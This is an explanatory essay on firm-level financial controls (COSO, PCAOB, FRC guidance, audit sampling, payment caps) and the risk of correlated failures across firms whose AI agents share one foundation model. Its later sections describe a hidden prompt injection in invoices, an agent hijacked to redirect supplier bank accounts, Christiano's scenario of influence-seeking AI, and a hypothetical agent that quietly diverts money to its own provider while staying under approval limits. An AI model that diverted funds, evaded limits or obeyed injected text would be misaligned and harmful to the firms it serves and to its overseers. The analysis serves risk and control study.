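# Correlated AI agent behavior across firms and the limits of firm-level internal controls

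## How a firm's financial controls work and what they assume about error

Correlated AI agent behavior is the tendency of AI agents at different firms to take the same action, including the same mistake, because they run on the same model. An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as issuing a purchase order or preparing a payment, with limited human involvement. Developers usually build agents on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that can support many products. One company, the model provider, trains, updates and serves the model for all of its customers, so purchasing, payment and bookkeeping agents at thousands of firms can share it. A fault in the model can therefore be the common cause of the same failure at many firms, even without any contact between them.

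Internal control, which firms used long before AI, is the set of procedures a firm uses to prevent, detect and correct error and fraud in its operations and accounts. Each firm designs its own controls, and its managers and auditors judge them for that firm alone. People disagree about whether this is still enough when AI agents at different firms share a model. Nobody appears to have documented an economy-wide loss from such sharing so far.

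A deviation is any action by an agent that departs from what the firm authorized, whether the cause is error, outside manipulation or the agent's own aims. A diversion is a deviation that moves money or other resources to someone not entitled to them.

### One invoice, from order to audit

An imaginary furniture maker orders 400 sets of hinges at $12 each, for a total of $4,800. The order is one of about 10,000 purchases the firm makes in a year.

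A purchase begins when a buyer picks a supplier from an approved list and sends a purchase order, which fixes what the firm has agreed to buy and at what price. Someone other than the buyer keeps the list, so that the buyer can't invent a supplier and then order from it. An AI agent doing the buyer's job has to work out the terms from contracts and earlier orders, and it can misread them. COSO, the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission, is a joint body of five accounting and finance associations whose control framework is used by companies around the world. Its *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a procurement team used an AI tool to extract discount terms from supplier contracts, and the tool took one vendor's unfamiliar wording to mean that there was no discount. If an agent placed orders based on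 a mistake like that, the firm would overpay, and checking the invoice against the order wouldn't reveal the error, because the order itself would have the wrong price.

The hinges arrive, the warehouse records the delivery, and the supplier sends its invoice as a PDF. A clerk now checks that the firm ordered the goods, that it received them, and that the price agrees. An agent has to turn the PDF into data before it can compare anything, and it can misread the invoice as easily as it can get the comparison wrong. Older invoice software followed fixed rules, but COSO warns that a generative model's outputs are "probabilistic and can be confidently wrong" and that firms should treat them as claims that need checking. The usual safeguard is a confidence score. The agent processes invoices with a high score, and people look at the rest. COSO also suggests human review of new invoice templates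 and a monthly accuracy check on a sample. These measures help with invoices that score low, but an invoice that the model misreads with a high score goes through unless it happens to be in the monthly sample.

COSO's example record for an invoice reader lists a third-party model, GPT-4o, and its example risk assessment includes how often the vendor updates the model. So part of the matching step is already outside the firm.

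The next control is the approval limit. Suppose a department head may approve invoices up to $5,000 and larger ones go to the finance director. The limit reserves the director's time for larger invoices, and an old way around it is to split one large purchase into several small ones. When an agent does the work, the firm sets a threshold below which the agent may approve or post on its own, so a $4,800 invoice may pass without any person seeing it. The power to change the threshold then matters at least as much as the power to approve an invoice. COSO lists "threshold creep" among the risks and recommends that several people approve any change. It also recommends that the people who configure the agent not review its output.

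A treasury employee, who neither placed the order nor approved the invoice, then releases the payment. This arrangement, called segregation of duties, divides a transaction among several parties so that none can both commit and conceal a wrong. COSO's *Internal Control — Integrated Framework* (2013) treats it as a normal part of control, alongside approvals, verifications and reconciliations. Where dividing the work isn't practical, management has to find another control. When agents do these jobs, software permissions separate the duties, so the purchasing agent can't release money and the payment agent can't add suppliers.

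AI agents can each have proper permissions and still produce a bad result together. In *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap*, Acciarri and Sullivan (2026) describe a technology company whose agents worked on four separate software platforms. One agent closed sales, another booked the revenue, a third bought outside services and a fourth updated commissions. Every access review passed because no agent had conflicting powers on its own platform. Nobody reviewed the chain from end to end, and after nine months an internal audit found 87 cases in which the commission exceeded what the company had made on the sale. Acciarri and Sullivan work for PwC, which sells advice on this problem, and they don't name the company, which may be a composite. Their account is good evidence that permitted steps can combine into such a failure, but it doesn't show how often this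 happens.

At the end of the month, a bookkeeper reconciles the ledger with the bank statement and investigates any differences. Reconciliation is a detective control, which finds errors after they happen, whereas the approval limit is a preventive one. The reconciliation agent in COSO's example posts an entry by itself only if the match scores above a tested threshold and breaks no policy. It leaves everything else for a person. COSO also describes a tool that recorded expected expenses from the pattern of past invoices. When one supplier switched from monthly to quarterly bills, the tool didn't register the change, and the monthly expense disappeared from the books. The month-end comparison of actual with expected figures caught the error because it didn't depend on how the tool interpreted the invoices.

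The audit comes last. For companies listed in the United States, the external auditor follows the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB); other bodies set the rules for private firms and for most other countries. Under *AS 2201*, the PCAOB's standard for auditing internal control, the auditor often starts with a walkthrough. She follows a single transaction, such as the hinge invoice, from its origin to the financial records, using the same documents and systems as the staff and asking them questions along the way. Then she tests the most important controls.

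Agents fit awkwardly into this standard. The PCAOB generally expects an automated control to carry less risk than one that depends on a person, provided that the firm's general controls over its computer systems work. If the auditor verifies that a fully automated control hasn't changed since she last tested it, she may rely on it without repeating the test. That is sensible for a program that computes interest from a rate table, but much less so for an agent. Acciarri and Sullivan point out that agents can behave differently from one run to the next when inputs or context change, and the vendor may update the model between audits. An auditor could easily misapply the standard by treating an agent as fixed software.

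### Reasonable, material, tolerable

None of these steps is supposed to be perfect. COSO defines internal control as a process that gives "reasonable assurance" that the firm will meet its objectives in operations, reporting and compliance. COSO deliberately stops short of promising certainty because people judge badly and make simple errors, managers override controls, people collude, and some events are outside the firm's control.

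The PCAOB uses a narrower concept, internal control over financial reporting. It includes keeping accurate records, making payments only as management has authorized, and preventing or promptly detecting unauthorized use of the company's assets. The last part covers only use "that could have a material effect on the financial statements", so a small diversion of assets can fall outside it.

Materiality is the size above which a misstatement could change the decisions of someone relying on a firm's accounts. Under the US legal test, which comes from the 1976 Supreme Court case *TSC Industries v. Northway*, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would very likely have seen it as significantly changing the total mix of information. The PCAOB's *AS 2105* requires the auditor to express materiality as an amount of money for the financial statements as a whole, considering the company's earnings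 and other circumstances. The auditor then sets a lower figure, the tolerable misstatement, for individual accounts, so that several undetected errors are unlikely to add up to a material one.

If the figure for the furniture maker is $1 million and its agent pays ten bogus invoices of $4,800 in a year, the $48,000 loss is less than 5% of that figure. Who commits the fraud also matters. The PCAOB treats fraud by senior management, however small, as an indicator of a material weakness, which is a flaw in the controls that leaves a reasonable possibility of a material misstatement getting through. Management must also tell the auditor about immaterial fraud by employees with a significant role in the controls. The PCAOB wrote these rules about people, and it isn't obvious how they apply to an AI purchasing agent. In any case, the auditor doesn't have to search for flaws less severe than a material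 weakness, or test a control whose failure couldn't plausibly lead to a material misstatement.

Auditors usually judge a control by how often it fails. The PCAOB's *AS 2315* defines the tolerable rate as the highest rate of control failures an auditor can accept and still rely on the control as planned. A rate of 5% or less might be reasonable if the auditor plans to rely heavily on the control and has little other evidence, while 10% or more might be acceptable if she plans to rely on it less or has other tests to draw on. (Auditors also call these failures "deviations", but "control failure" avoids confusion with deviations in an agent's behavior.) A control failure doesn't necessarily cause a loss. A payment with no sign of the required approval may still have been proper, so errors in the accounts ordinarily occur at a lower rate than control failures.

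### Why 59 invoices can be enough

Auditors can't check every transaction a firm makes, so they use audit sampling, which means testing some transactions to draw a conclusion about all of them.

Suppose the matching control fails on exactly 5% of the furniture maker's invoices. An invoice drawn at random then has a 95% chance of being fine, and the chance that *n* random invoices are all fine is 0.95 to the power *n*. The auditor wants a sample large enough that, if the true failure rate were 5% or worse, the chance of finding no failures would be at most 5%. With 58 invoices that chance is 0.95^58, or about 0.051, and with 59 it is 0.95^59, or about 0.048. So if she expects no failures, draws 59 invoices and finds none, she can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 5%.

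The PCAOB uses nearly the same number in an example. With a tolerable rate of 5%, finding no failures in a sample of 60 can leave an acceptably low risk, while finding two or more can make the risk too high. Even one failure is too many for 95% confidence, because a control that fails 5% of the time produces one failure or none in 60 draws about 19% of the time. Looser requirements allow smaller samples, such as 29 clean invoices for a tolerable rate of 10% at 95% confidence, or 45 for a rate of 5% at 90% confidence.

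Finding no errors in a sample of 59 invoices supports almost the same conclusion whether the firm handles 10,000 invoices a year or a million.

The auditor hasn't shown that the control always works, and she doesn't claim to have. If the match fails on one invoice in a hundred, a random sample of 59 contains no failures about 55% of the time. If it fails on one in a thousand, or ten invoices a year at the furniture maker, the sample contains no failures about 94% of the time. The test is meant to rule out a control that fails often. It will usually miss a rare failure, and the standards allow for this.

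### Where independence matters and where it doesn't

Some of the auditing tools above rely on frauds and errors happening independently of one another, but others don't. The claim people sometimes make, that auditing as a whole assumes independence, is therefore too broad.

Audit sampling within one firm does not assume that errors are independent of one another. Suppose 500 of a year's 10,000 invoices are wrong. A random sample of 59 will miss all 500 a little less than 5% of the time, whether a single misread template caused them all in March or 500 unrelated slips occurred throughout the year. The errors are already fixed when the auditor draws her sample, so the only chance involved is in the draw.

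An auditor who selects her sample carelessly can miss clustered errors. If she took all 59 invoices from June because the June file was at hand, she would have no chance of finding the March cluster. The PCAOB therefore requires that every item have an opportunity to be selected, and recommends a method that can draw from the whole period under audit.

A second condition is that the auditor recognizes a bad invoice when she sees one. The PCAOB calls the danger that she won't recognize it "nonsampling risk," and notes that an auditor can apply a procedure to every item and still miss a material misstatement. A bogus invoice with a matching purchase order and delivery record may look fine however many invoices she draws. The 59-item calculation leaves this risk out. The PCAOB relies on planning, supervision and the quality of the audit firm's work to keep it negligible.

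Segregation of duties, by contrast, depends mainly on the people involved being independent of each other. Suppose a clerk misses one bad invoice in 20, and so does the manager who checks after her. If their errors are independent, one bad invoice in 400 gets past both. If the manager misses exactly the invoices the clerk missed, one in 20 gets through and the second check adds nothing. Real colleagues fall somewhere in between, because they share training, deadlines and a boss. Segregation protects against theft in a similar way, because a dishonest buyer needs the help of a dishonest treasurer, which most buyers don't have.

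The standard-setters know that these controls can fail. COSO lists "two or more people colluding" among the ways around controls, and the PCAOB names collusion and management override as inherent limits. Collusion requires people to find each other, trust each other and keep quiet, but two agents running on the same model could make the same mistake without any arrangement. A firm that has one model both prepare and check its payments may therefore have less separation of duties than its organization chart suggests. COSO's 2013 list of limitations doesn't include this kind of shared error. The closest entry is probably "external events beyond the organization's control", which would at least cover a bad update from the model provider.

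Correlation doesn't affect sampling, but sampling is also little help in testing segregation of duties, the control that correlation damages most. The PCAOB notes that sampling generally doesn't apply to controls that depend mainly on segregation of duties, since they leave few documents to sample. The auditor has to ask questions and observe instead.

Independence also comes into the way auditors combine their own checks. An appendix to the PCAOB's sampling standard has a planning formula:

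AR = IR × CR × AP × TD

AR, the audit risk, is the chance that a misstatement larger than the tolerable amount occurs and every check misses it. IR is the chance that it occurs, and CR is the chance that the firm's controls miss it. AP is the chance that the auditor's analytical procedures, such as comparing this year's costs with last year's, also miss it, and TD is the chance that her detailed tests do too. In the PCAOB's worked example, IR is 1, CR is 0.5 and AP is 0.3. To keep audit risk at 5%, the auditor can accept a TD of 0.05 / (1 × 0.5 × 0.3), or about 33%.

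The PCAOB calls these "independent risks", but the formula doesn't require them to be independent. AP and TD are each defined as the chance of a miss given that the earlier checks have already missed, and these chances multiply correctly however much the checks have in common. But the formula can understate the risk if an auditor estimates each chance on its own. If the analytical procedures miss exactly what the firm's controls miss, AP should be 1 instead of 0.3, and the true audit risk is 0.5 × 0.33, or about 17%, more than three times what the auditor planned for. The PCAOB rightly offers the formula as an aid to thinking and not as complete mathematics.

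Auditors also take common causes into account when they find them. The PCAOB tells them to consider the number, nature and cause of failures, and to consider the implications more broadly once they discover fraud. When judging how serious a flaw is, they must ask whether controls are interdependent and whether several small flaws together amount to a material weakness. An auditor who found that one misread template had caused 500 bad invoices would be expected to check for its effects across the whole firm.

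Materiality applies to one reporting entity at a time and involves no assumption that errors are independent. Within a corporate group, the PCAOB requires auditors to consider how errors add up. If a company has twenty subsidiaries, the auditor sets the tolerable misstatement at each one low enough that the undetected errors are unlikely, in total, to distort the group's accounts. But nobody is responsible for adding up the tolerances of twenty unrelated companies, each of which has its own investors and its own materiality figure.

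Relying on each firm's own controls is reasonable if different firms' mistakes are mostly unrelated. Clerks at a furniture maker in Ohio and a dental supplier in Oregon may both misread an invoice this year, but they are unlikely to make the same mistake in the same week. That may not hold when one model acts inside thousands of these separate systems.

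## The view that each firm's own controls are enough

Defenders of firm-level control reply that a firm doesn't need to know what other firms' agents are doing. If the furniture maker limits how much its agent can spend and whom it can pay, its losses from a mistake stay small even if agents at every firm in the country make the same one.

The bodies that write and apply control rules mostly take this approach for granted. COSO adapts its 2013 framework to generative AI but keeps it intact, saying that "GenAI doesn't change that foundation; it changes the terrain". *COSO aligns AI governance with internal control guidance* (2026), by the audit and consulting firm RSM Canada, concludes that generative AI risk is "an internal control issue". The Center for Audit Quality (CAQ, 2026), which represents US audit firms, holds that long-established tools such as internal controls "remain effective"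 against fraud at a time of rapid technological change, though it was summarizing a forum on fraud in general. None of these sources was responding to the worry about shared models.

### What the guidance says about shared failures

COSO comes closest to the problem when it discusses vendors. A firm that buys its AI sees little of the training data, the updates or the vendor's controls, so COSO wants it to reassess the risk before a vendor's change affects operations. In one of COSO's cases, a legal team used AI to extract termination clauses from supplier contracts. In its quarterly monitoring, the team found that an update to a vendor's text-recognition software had made the results worse, and it went back to the old version within 24 hours.

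This is a good example of a firm catching a fault that came from outside. But the fault could have been there for up to three months, and other customers who took the same update presumably had it too. COSO tells firms to communicate with customers, partners, regulators and investors when AI materially affects them, but doesn't mention other users of the same software. It also warns that small errors can grow into "systemic issues", meaning errors that spread through one organization.

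The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, described its March 2026 guidance as the first from any audit regulator on generative and agentic AI (*Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies*, 2026). The guidance covers the tools that audit firms use in their own work, so it applies only indirectly to a client's purchasing or payment agents. The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) is also limited to audit quality on the engagements where a firm uses a tool.

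The FRC's guidance covers shared failures, but only within one audit firm. In one example, a firm plans to use a single tool to summarize board minutes across its whole UK practice, and first tests it on companies of different sizes and sectors. The FRC suggests that firms monitor their tools for patterns of failure. Someone at an audit firm would therefore be responsible for finding a flaw that affected a hundred of its clients, but nobody would be responsible for finding the same flaw if it reached the clients of five audit firms through a shared model.

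In the United States, the PCAOB has issued no standard or staff guidance specific to AI, according to Fieldguide, which sells software to auditors. CalCPA, California's society of accountants, notes that the PCAOB's amendments on technology-assisted analysis don't specifically cover AI either. The law firm King & Spalding reports that in 2025 PCAOB staff asked audit committee chairs what technology risks they discuss with their auditors, including the potential impact of AI. Here too, the staff treated AI as a matter between one company and its auditor.

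These bodies write for people who are responsible for one firm's books and can't do much about any other firm's, so it would be a mistake to conclude that they have studied shared failures and found them harmless.

### A capped agent

The best argument for firm-level control is that some limits work even if nobody knows why the agent went wrong. Suppose the furniture maker lets an agent pay out up to $20,000 a day, and only to suppliers on the approved list, which the agent can't change. Payments go out five days a week, and a bookkeeper reconciles the accounts on Friday evening. In the worst possible week every dollar goes out wrongly, and the firm loses

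5 × $20,000 = $100,000.

More generally, if *C* is the daily cap and *D* is the number of payment days before someone stops the agent, the firm can lose at most *C* × *D*. If the bookkeeper needs two more payment days to find the problem, *D* is 7 and the maximum loss is $140,000.

This formula has no term for other firms or for correlation, written ρ. Correlation is the degree to which a deviation at one firm makes the same deviation at another more likely, and it ranges from 0 for independent deviations to 1 for identical ones. If agents at 10,000 firms make the same mistake in the same week, the furniture maker still loses at most $100,000.

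The realistic loss is usually smaller. To get an invoice paid, a thief first has to become an approved supplier or take over the account of one. If the agent only overpays an honest supplier, the firm can ask for the money back. If the firm also capped payments at $5,000 a day for each supplier, one dishonest supplier could take at most $25,000 in the week. A fixed rule that every payment needs a purchase order and a delivery record would make theft even harder.

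All of this requires the limits to be enforced outside the model. If the bank or the payment software enforces the cap, it blocks any payment that would take the day's total above $20,000, whatever the agent does. The agent can misread a cap written only in its instructions, just as it can misread an invoice. The FRC recommends complementing models whose behavior isn't fully predictable with fixed rules on what an AI tool may do and when it needs human authorization. COSO adds that conventional automation is sometimes more reliable and less risky than generative AI.

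Someone also has to notice the loss, and a weekly reconciliation may miss it, because a bogus invoice that the bookkeeping agent has recorded as a normal expense will match the bank statement. If nobody notices for 50 weeks, the loss could reach $5 million, five times the furniture maker's materiality figure, without the agent ever exceeding its daily cap.

The caps at 10,000 such firms also limit the worst-case total loss to 10,000 × $100,000, or $1 billion a week. But nobody chose that limit, because each firm set its own cap of $20,000 a day after looking at its own accounts and had no reason to work out the total.

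### Coupa's payment agent

A firm can go further and bar the agent from releasing money at all. In August 2026 Coupa, which sells purchasing and payment software, reported that its payment agent had run 14 batches containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million in its first five weeks. The agent couldn't send the money itself; a person or a separate system had to approve the release first, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*.

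This is a vendor's account of its own product. The trade news site CFOtech attributes the figures to a single customer, which used about $27 of AI credits and saved $2,000 in staff spending in one week. The case is decent evidence that a firm can give an agent most of the work of paying suppliers while keeping the last step, but it doesn't show how often the agent makes mistakes.

If the agent can't release money, *C* is zero for the agent acting alone. It can still submit a bad payment for approval, so the protection depends on how carefully the approver checks. The average batch contained about 171 payments and $1.4 million. At one minute per payment, checking a batch would take almost three hours, and customers buy the product partly to save that time.

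COSO counts a firm as relying on the AI if a manager approves entries using only what the AI produced, but not if someone repeats the match on all or a sample of the items and documents the review. So a manager who reads the agent's summary and clicks "approve" adds much less protection than one might expect from the term "human approval". The FRC also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output too readily, when people decide whether an agent should proceed. Having a "separate system" give the approval instead is not much better if that system runs on the same model as the agent.

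### Who bears the loss

Defenders of firm-level control can also argue that firms have a financial incentive to choose their controls carefully. The furniture maker, for example, loses its own money if its cap is too high. COSO and the vendors seem to assume something like this. COSO tells firms to align their use of AI with their own appetite for risk. Tipalti, which sells payment software to more than 6,500 customers, lets each customer decide which tasks the agent may do alone and which need human approval.

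Suppose that raising the daily cap from $20,000 to $40,000 would save the furniture maker $5,000 a year in staff time but add $100,000 to the most it could lose in a week. The higher cap is worth it if the managers think the chance of one such worst-case week is below 5% a year, because the expected extra loss is then less than the $5,000 saved. The managers know their suppliers and staff, so they can probably estimate that chance better than a regulator or a model provider could.

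This is convincing for the furniture maker's own money, but the calculation leaves out the effect of its choice on other firms. Someone who wants to manipulate a model into paying bogus invoices might not bother for $100,000. If the same trick works at 10,000 firms, the prize could be as much as $1 billion. When the furniture maker doubles its cap, it increases that prize by 0.01%, which makes an attack on all the firms very slightly more attractive. No firm would pay anything to avoid such a small effect, but if all 10,000 double their caps, the prize doubles too.

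Firms also have little reason to share what they find. Suppose the furniture maker's bookkeeper spends a week tracing a bad payment to the way the model reads a certain kind of invoice. Her discovery could protect every other firm that uses the model, but the furniture maker gains nothing by telling them and may be embarrassed. The other firms benefit only if they hear about the fault, even if, as defenders sometimes claim, one firm among thousands is bound to notice it. A law or contract could require firms to report such faults, but that would go beyond relying on each firm's own controls.

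### Same model, different agents

A third reason for confidence is that agents running on the same model can still differ from firm to firm. PwC's *Validating multi-agent AI systems* (2025) divides an agent into four parts: a profile that sets its task and configuration, a memory, a planning component, and the actions it can take in other software. If two firms use the same model, their agents will usually differ in at least their profile, their memory and the software they act in. PwC therefore recommends a new risk assessment each time someone reuses an agent in a different system.

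The differences may also grow with use. Tipalti's agent draws on each customer's supplier history, ledger and policies, and applies that customer's corrections to later invoices.

Permissions can prevent losses at some firms even when the agents' errors are perfectly correlated. Suppose the same model reads a $4,800 invoice as $48,000 at three firms. The first firm has software that compares the invoice with the purchase order under a fixed rule and stops the payment. The second has a daily cap of $20,000, which also blocks the payment. The third has a high cap and doesn't require a purchase order, so it pays ten times what it owes.

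This argument is right that firms sharing a model won't necessarily share losses. It is less clear how often they do, partly because firms have more in common than the model. Coupa (2026) lets customers build their own agents but also provides more than 20 ready-made ones that use "aggregated intelligence from Coupa's community data". The pooled data may well improve all of these agents, but it may also give them the same blind spots. Firms also share suppliers. A supplier that puts unusual discount terms in one customer's contract probably puts them in others, so agents at many firms may have to interpret the same confusing sentence. Finding out how much the differences between firms matter takes experiments on agents with different instructions and data, not just product descriptions.

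### Caps tend to rise

The capped-agent example depends on the cap staying where it is, which seems unlikely. Tipalti expects its customers to let the agent do more on its own as they come to trust it. In *The Agentic Enterprise Is Here* (2026), Salvatore Lombardo, Coupa's product chief, describes the goal as a system that "starts running things for you". COSO's rule that several people must approve a threshold change can prevent a careless increase, but not one they all favor.

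Each increase can be sensible for the firm that makes it. The FRC accepts that less extensive review may be appropriate if a tool consistently does well in testing, and in one of its examples nobody reviews the tool's classifications contract by contract. COSO expects firms to judge AI systems increasingly by ranges of acceptable error instead of a single pass or fail. A firm that does this has no particular reason to react to a few small losses within the range.

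But a good record is weak evidence about rare faults. Suppose a serious fault has a one in five chance of appearing in any year, and the furniture maker doubles its cap after each year without trouble. It has a 51% chance (0.8³) of three good years in a row. By then the cap is $160,000 a day, and the most the firm can lose in a five-day week has risen from $100,000 to $800,000.

If the fault is in a shared model, other firms' good records provide little extra reassurance. Ten thousand firms could all have three good years because the same fault hadn't appeared yet, and many of them would have raised their caps by the time it did.

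## The view that shared models create losses no firm's controls can see

A payment cap limits what one firm can lose, but it doesn't measure how likely thousands of firms are to reach their caps in the same week. People who worry about shared models think these simultaneous losses are the danger that matters, and that nobody can judge that danger by looking at one firm at a time.

AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave an early version of the argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He imagines that training produces some AI systems that seek influence for themselves. They behave well at first, because being useful and looking harmless is a good way to gain influence. Occasionally one fails badly. For example, an automated corporation may "just take the money and run". Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it couldn't recover from what he calls a "correlated automation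 failure", in which many systems fail together. The influence-seeking systems then lose their reason to behave, since they care more about who holds power after the collapse than about getting along with existing institutions.

In his account, the trigger is probably a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few automated systems malfunction in response. This worsens the disturbance and exposes more systems to conditions unlike those they were trained on, so they fail too.

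Christiano was writing about people losing control of society, a much larger failure than bogus invoices. He doesn't discuss small diversions or whether the systems communicate, and he says he doesn't know how often training would produce such systems. But he also remarks that people who are good at stopping small failures early may never get a medium-sized one to warn them, and this applies quite directly to financial controls. When a bookkeeper reverses a bad payment and moves on, she has done her job, but nobody outside the firm learns from it.

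Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, raise a related concern from the perspective of bank supervision in a preliminary monograph, *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They argue that when many institutions depend on the same AI model, one fault can hit all of them. It is then no longer safe to assume that trouble at one institution mostly has its own causes and that the rest of the system can therefore absorb it. They call a group of agents that share a model a fleet.

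Firms may be able to see part of these losses. The furniture maker may well notice that it paid a bogus invoice, but its records can't show that 900 other firms paid the same one. It may also know too little about the model to foresee the risk. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, point out that regulators usually assume a firm can foresee and control the risks it creates, while much of the relevant knowledge lies with the model's developer and the companies that adapt it. Those companies may keep what they know confidential, or may not know that they have created a risk. Other risks come from the way several suppliers' technologies interact, and may not appear until the customer uses the finished system. The developer doesn't know how each customer will use the model. Reed and colleagues would still hold the firm primarily responsible, but they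 think regulation should also cover its suppliers.

### How deviations become linked

The simplest link between firms' losses is a flaw in the model they share. Suppose the model tends to mistake credit notes with a certain layout for new invoices. A supplier sends a credit note to cancel part of an earlier bill, so a firm that should get $300 back pays out another $300 instead. The same error can occur at every firm that uses the model and receives such a credit note, possibly months apart. Having a second agent on the same model check the payment may not help much, because it has the same flaw. Dung and Mai (2025) similarly argue that combining AI safety techniques adds protection only to the extent that their failures are uncorrelated.

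Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government's industry department, regard the repetition of one flaw across many agents as new. A company can start many agents from a single specification, and all of them will then have the same flaw, whereas employees think independently of one another. The market for models is also concentrated. According to Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, over 80% of deployments depend on just three model providers. Each provider sells several models and versions, so these deployments don't all share just three sets of flaws, though a flaw may survive from one version to the next.

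An outside event can also set off many agents at once. Nagaraj and Lee's examples include a bad model update and a "universal prompt injection", text that agents everywhere mistake for an instruction. For example, a thief could send the same PDF invoice to 10,000 firms, with a line in white type on a white background telling the agent that a manager has already approved payment. The thief doesn't need to know which firms use the vulnerable model. Firms that pay only approved suppliers will probably be safe, so the invoice will work at only some of the firms that use the model, but it will work at all of those within a few days.

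The event can be an ordinary change rather than an attack. If a large supplier starts writing dates with the day first, agents that expect the month first will read 5/3 as May 3 instead of March 5 and pay about two months late.

Agents can also affect each other. Suppose a thief takes over a hardware wholesaler's agent and uses it to tell ten customers' payment agents that the wholesaler has a new bank account. Those agents accept the message and enter the new account in a supplier directory that agents at other firms consult. Most of the firms that then pay the thief never received the false message, and their agents may run on different models.

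Nagaraj and Lee treat this as an epidemic. They write β for the average number of other agents that each affected agent goes on to affect. If β is below 1, the outbreak dies out after reaching a few agents. If it is above 1, the outbreak can reach a share *S* of the whole fleet, where

S = 1 − e^(−βS).

In one of their examples, compromises spread through technical connections such as shared tools and passwords with a strength of 0.8, and through agents persuading each other with a strength of 0.4. Neither route would sustain an outbreak alone. If an affected agent can spread the problem both ways, the combined strength, β, is 1.2, and an outbreak that takes off reaches about 31% of the fleet. A security team that checked only passwords and tools would conclude that the fleet was safe. The calculation assumes random connections between agents, which no real supply chain has, so the threshold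 is more useful as a warning than as a measurement.

### Copies with the same aim

In the deliberate case, the agents have an aim their firms never gave them. Suppose, for illustration, that training has left a model with a slight preference for its own continued use. The copy that buys software for the furniture maker orders $60 a month more in AI services than the firm needs, and records a plausible reason. Copies at 9,999 other firms do the same.

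Each copy has the same aim and much the same knowledge, and faces roughly the same purchase, so the copies can reach the same decision without communicating, as two copies of a chess program might choose the same move in the same position. An investigator who searched for messages between them would find none. The copies also don't have to agree on where the money should go, because they all already buy from the same provider.

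This is a special case of a tendency in the shared model, but the agent's aim matters. Misread credit notes vary in size, and a large one is likely to be noticed. An agent that knows about a $5,000 approval limit can keep every diversion below it. The cap still limits the firm's loss, but the agent has an incentive to find out how much the firm will tolerate.

Christiano's scenario makes this possibility easier to imagine but is not evidence that it happens. Software has coordinated without messages before. Reid and colleagues cite a study by Assad and colleagues of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing software, although the programs had no explicit way to communicate. But those programs could observe each other's prices and respond to them. A payment agent can't normally see what a copy of it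 does at another firm, so copies that divert money would have to rely entirely on being alike to coordinate. They would also need to stay alike despite different instructions, records and software, and only measurements can show whether they do.

### The same average and a worse bad year

Some basic probability shows why these links could matter even if they make no individual firm more likely to suffer a loss.

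Suppose there are *n* firms, each with a chance *p* of suffering a particular deviation in a given year. Let X_i equal 1 if firm *i* suffers it and 0 if not. The number of affected firms is then

N = X_1 + X_2 + … + X_n.

Each X_i has an average of *p*, so *N* has an average of *np*. This is true whether the deviations are independent or not.

The spread around that average is another matter. The variance of a single X_i is p(1 − p). To get the variance of *N*, one adds up the *n* separate variances and then adds a covariance for each ordered pair of different firms. There are n(n − 1) such pairs, and if every pair has the same correlation ρ, each covariance is ρp(1 − p). Therefore

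Var(N) = np(1 − p) + n(n − 1)ρp(1 − p) = np(1 − p)[1 + (n − 1)ρ].

This example uses 10,000 firms and a *p* of 1%. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, shows roughly how far a year's number typically falls from the average. The values of ρ are chosen only to illustrate the formula.

| Correlation ρ | Average number of affected firms | Standard deviation | Chance that a second firm is affected, given that the first is |
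|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 1% |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 14 | 1.01% |
| 0.01 | 100 | 100 | 2% |
| 0.1 | 100 | 315 | 10.9% |
| 1 | 100 | 995 | 100% |

The correlation is multiplied by *n* − 1, so even a tiny one matters when there are many firms. With about 10,000 firms, a correlation of 0.0001 doubles the variance. If the furniture maker combined its count with one other firm's, *n* would be 2, and even a correlation of 0.1 would raise the variance of the combined count by only 10%, which the two firms would have almost no chance of noticing.

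The average is 100 in every row. Correlation concentrates deviations in particular years without adding to the long-run total. It is therefore a concern only if 1,000 affected firms in one year are worse than 100 a year for ten years. That is plausible, since banks can recall only so many payments at once and fraud investigators can work on only so many cases.

An insurer that covers all 10,000 firms does have a reason to care whether their deviations are correlated. If the deviations are independent, it will rarely see more than 130 claims in a year, and it can hold enough money to pay them. Insurers use the term accumulation risk for the chance that one cause produces claims from many policyholders at once. Trout and colleagues warn that AI agents create this risk because most of them use models from a few providers.

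Even the standard deviation doesn't fully describe the bad years. Suppose there are 10,000 firms, and a common fault affects 1,090 of them in about one year in eleven and none in the remaining years. Alternatively, suppose about 90 firms a year have unrelated deviations, and about once in a thousand years a fault affects all 10,000. In both cases, the average is about 100 firms a year and the correlation is about 0.1. People would learn to handle the recurring fault in the first case, but probably nobody alive would have seen the fault that affects every firm in the second.

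The furniture maker can't tell from its own accounts which of these worlds it is in. In both, it has a 1% chance of suffering the deviation in any given year, the same as if all the firms were independent. An auditor could get a better estimate of *p* by checking every payment the firm has made, but she would learn nothing about ρ, because ρ describes pairs of firms. This is the most convincing part of the case against relying on firm-level controls, and it doesn't depend on any assumption about AI models.

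### Why a larger fleet doesn't dilute the shock

When agents deviate independently, the risks average out as the number of agents grows. In the example above, the standard deviation is 10 firms out of 10,000, or 0.1%, and that percentage shrinks as the number of firms grows. With a correlation of 0.1, the standard deviation is about 3% of the firms, and adding more firms barely reduces it.

In chapter 2 of their monograph, Nagaraj and Lee prove a similar result for extreme losses. They write the harm done by agent *k* as

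L_k = a_k J + ξ_k.

Here *J* represents the common shock, such as a bad model update. It equals *M* if the shock happens, which has probability *q*, and zero otherwise. The coefficient a_k is how strongly the shock affects agent *k*, and the last term, ξ_k, is harm from causes specific to that agent. Nagaraj and Lee assume that the ξ_k terms are independent of each other and of the shock, and that they have the same distribution, with finite variance.

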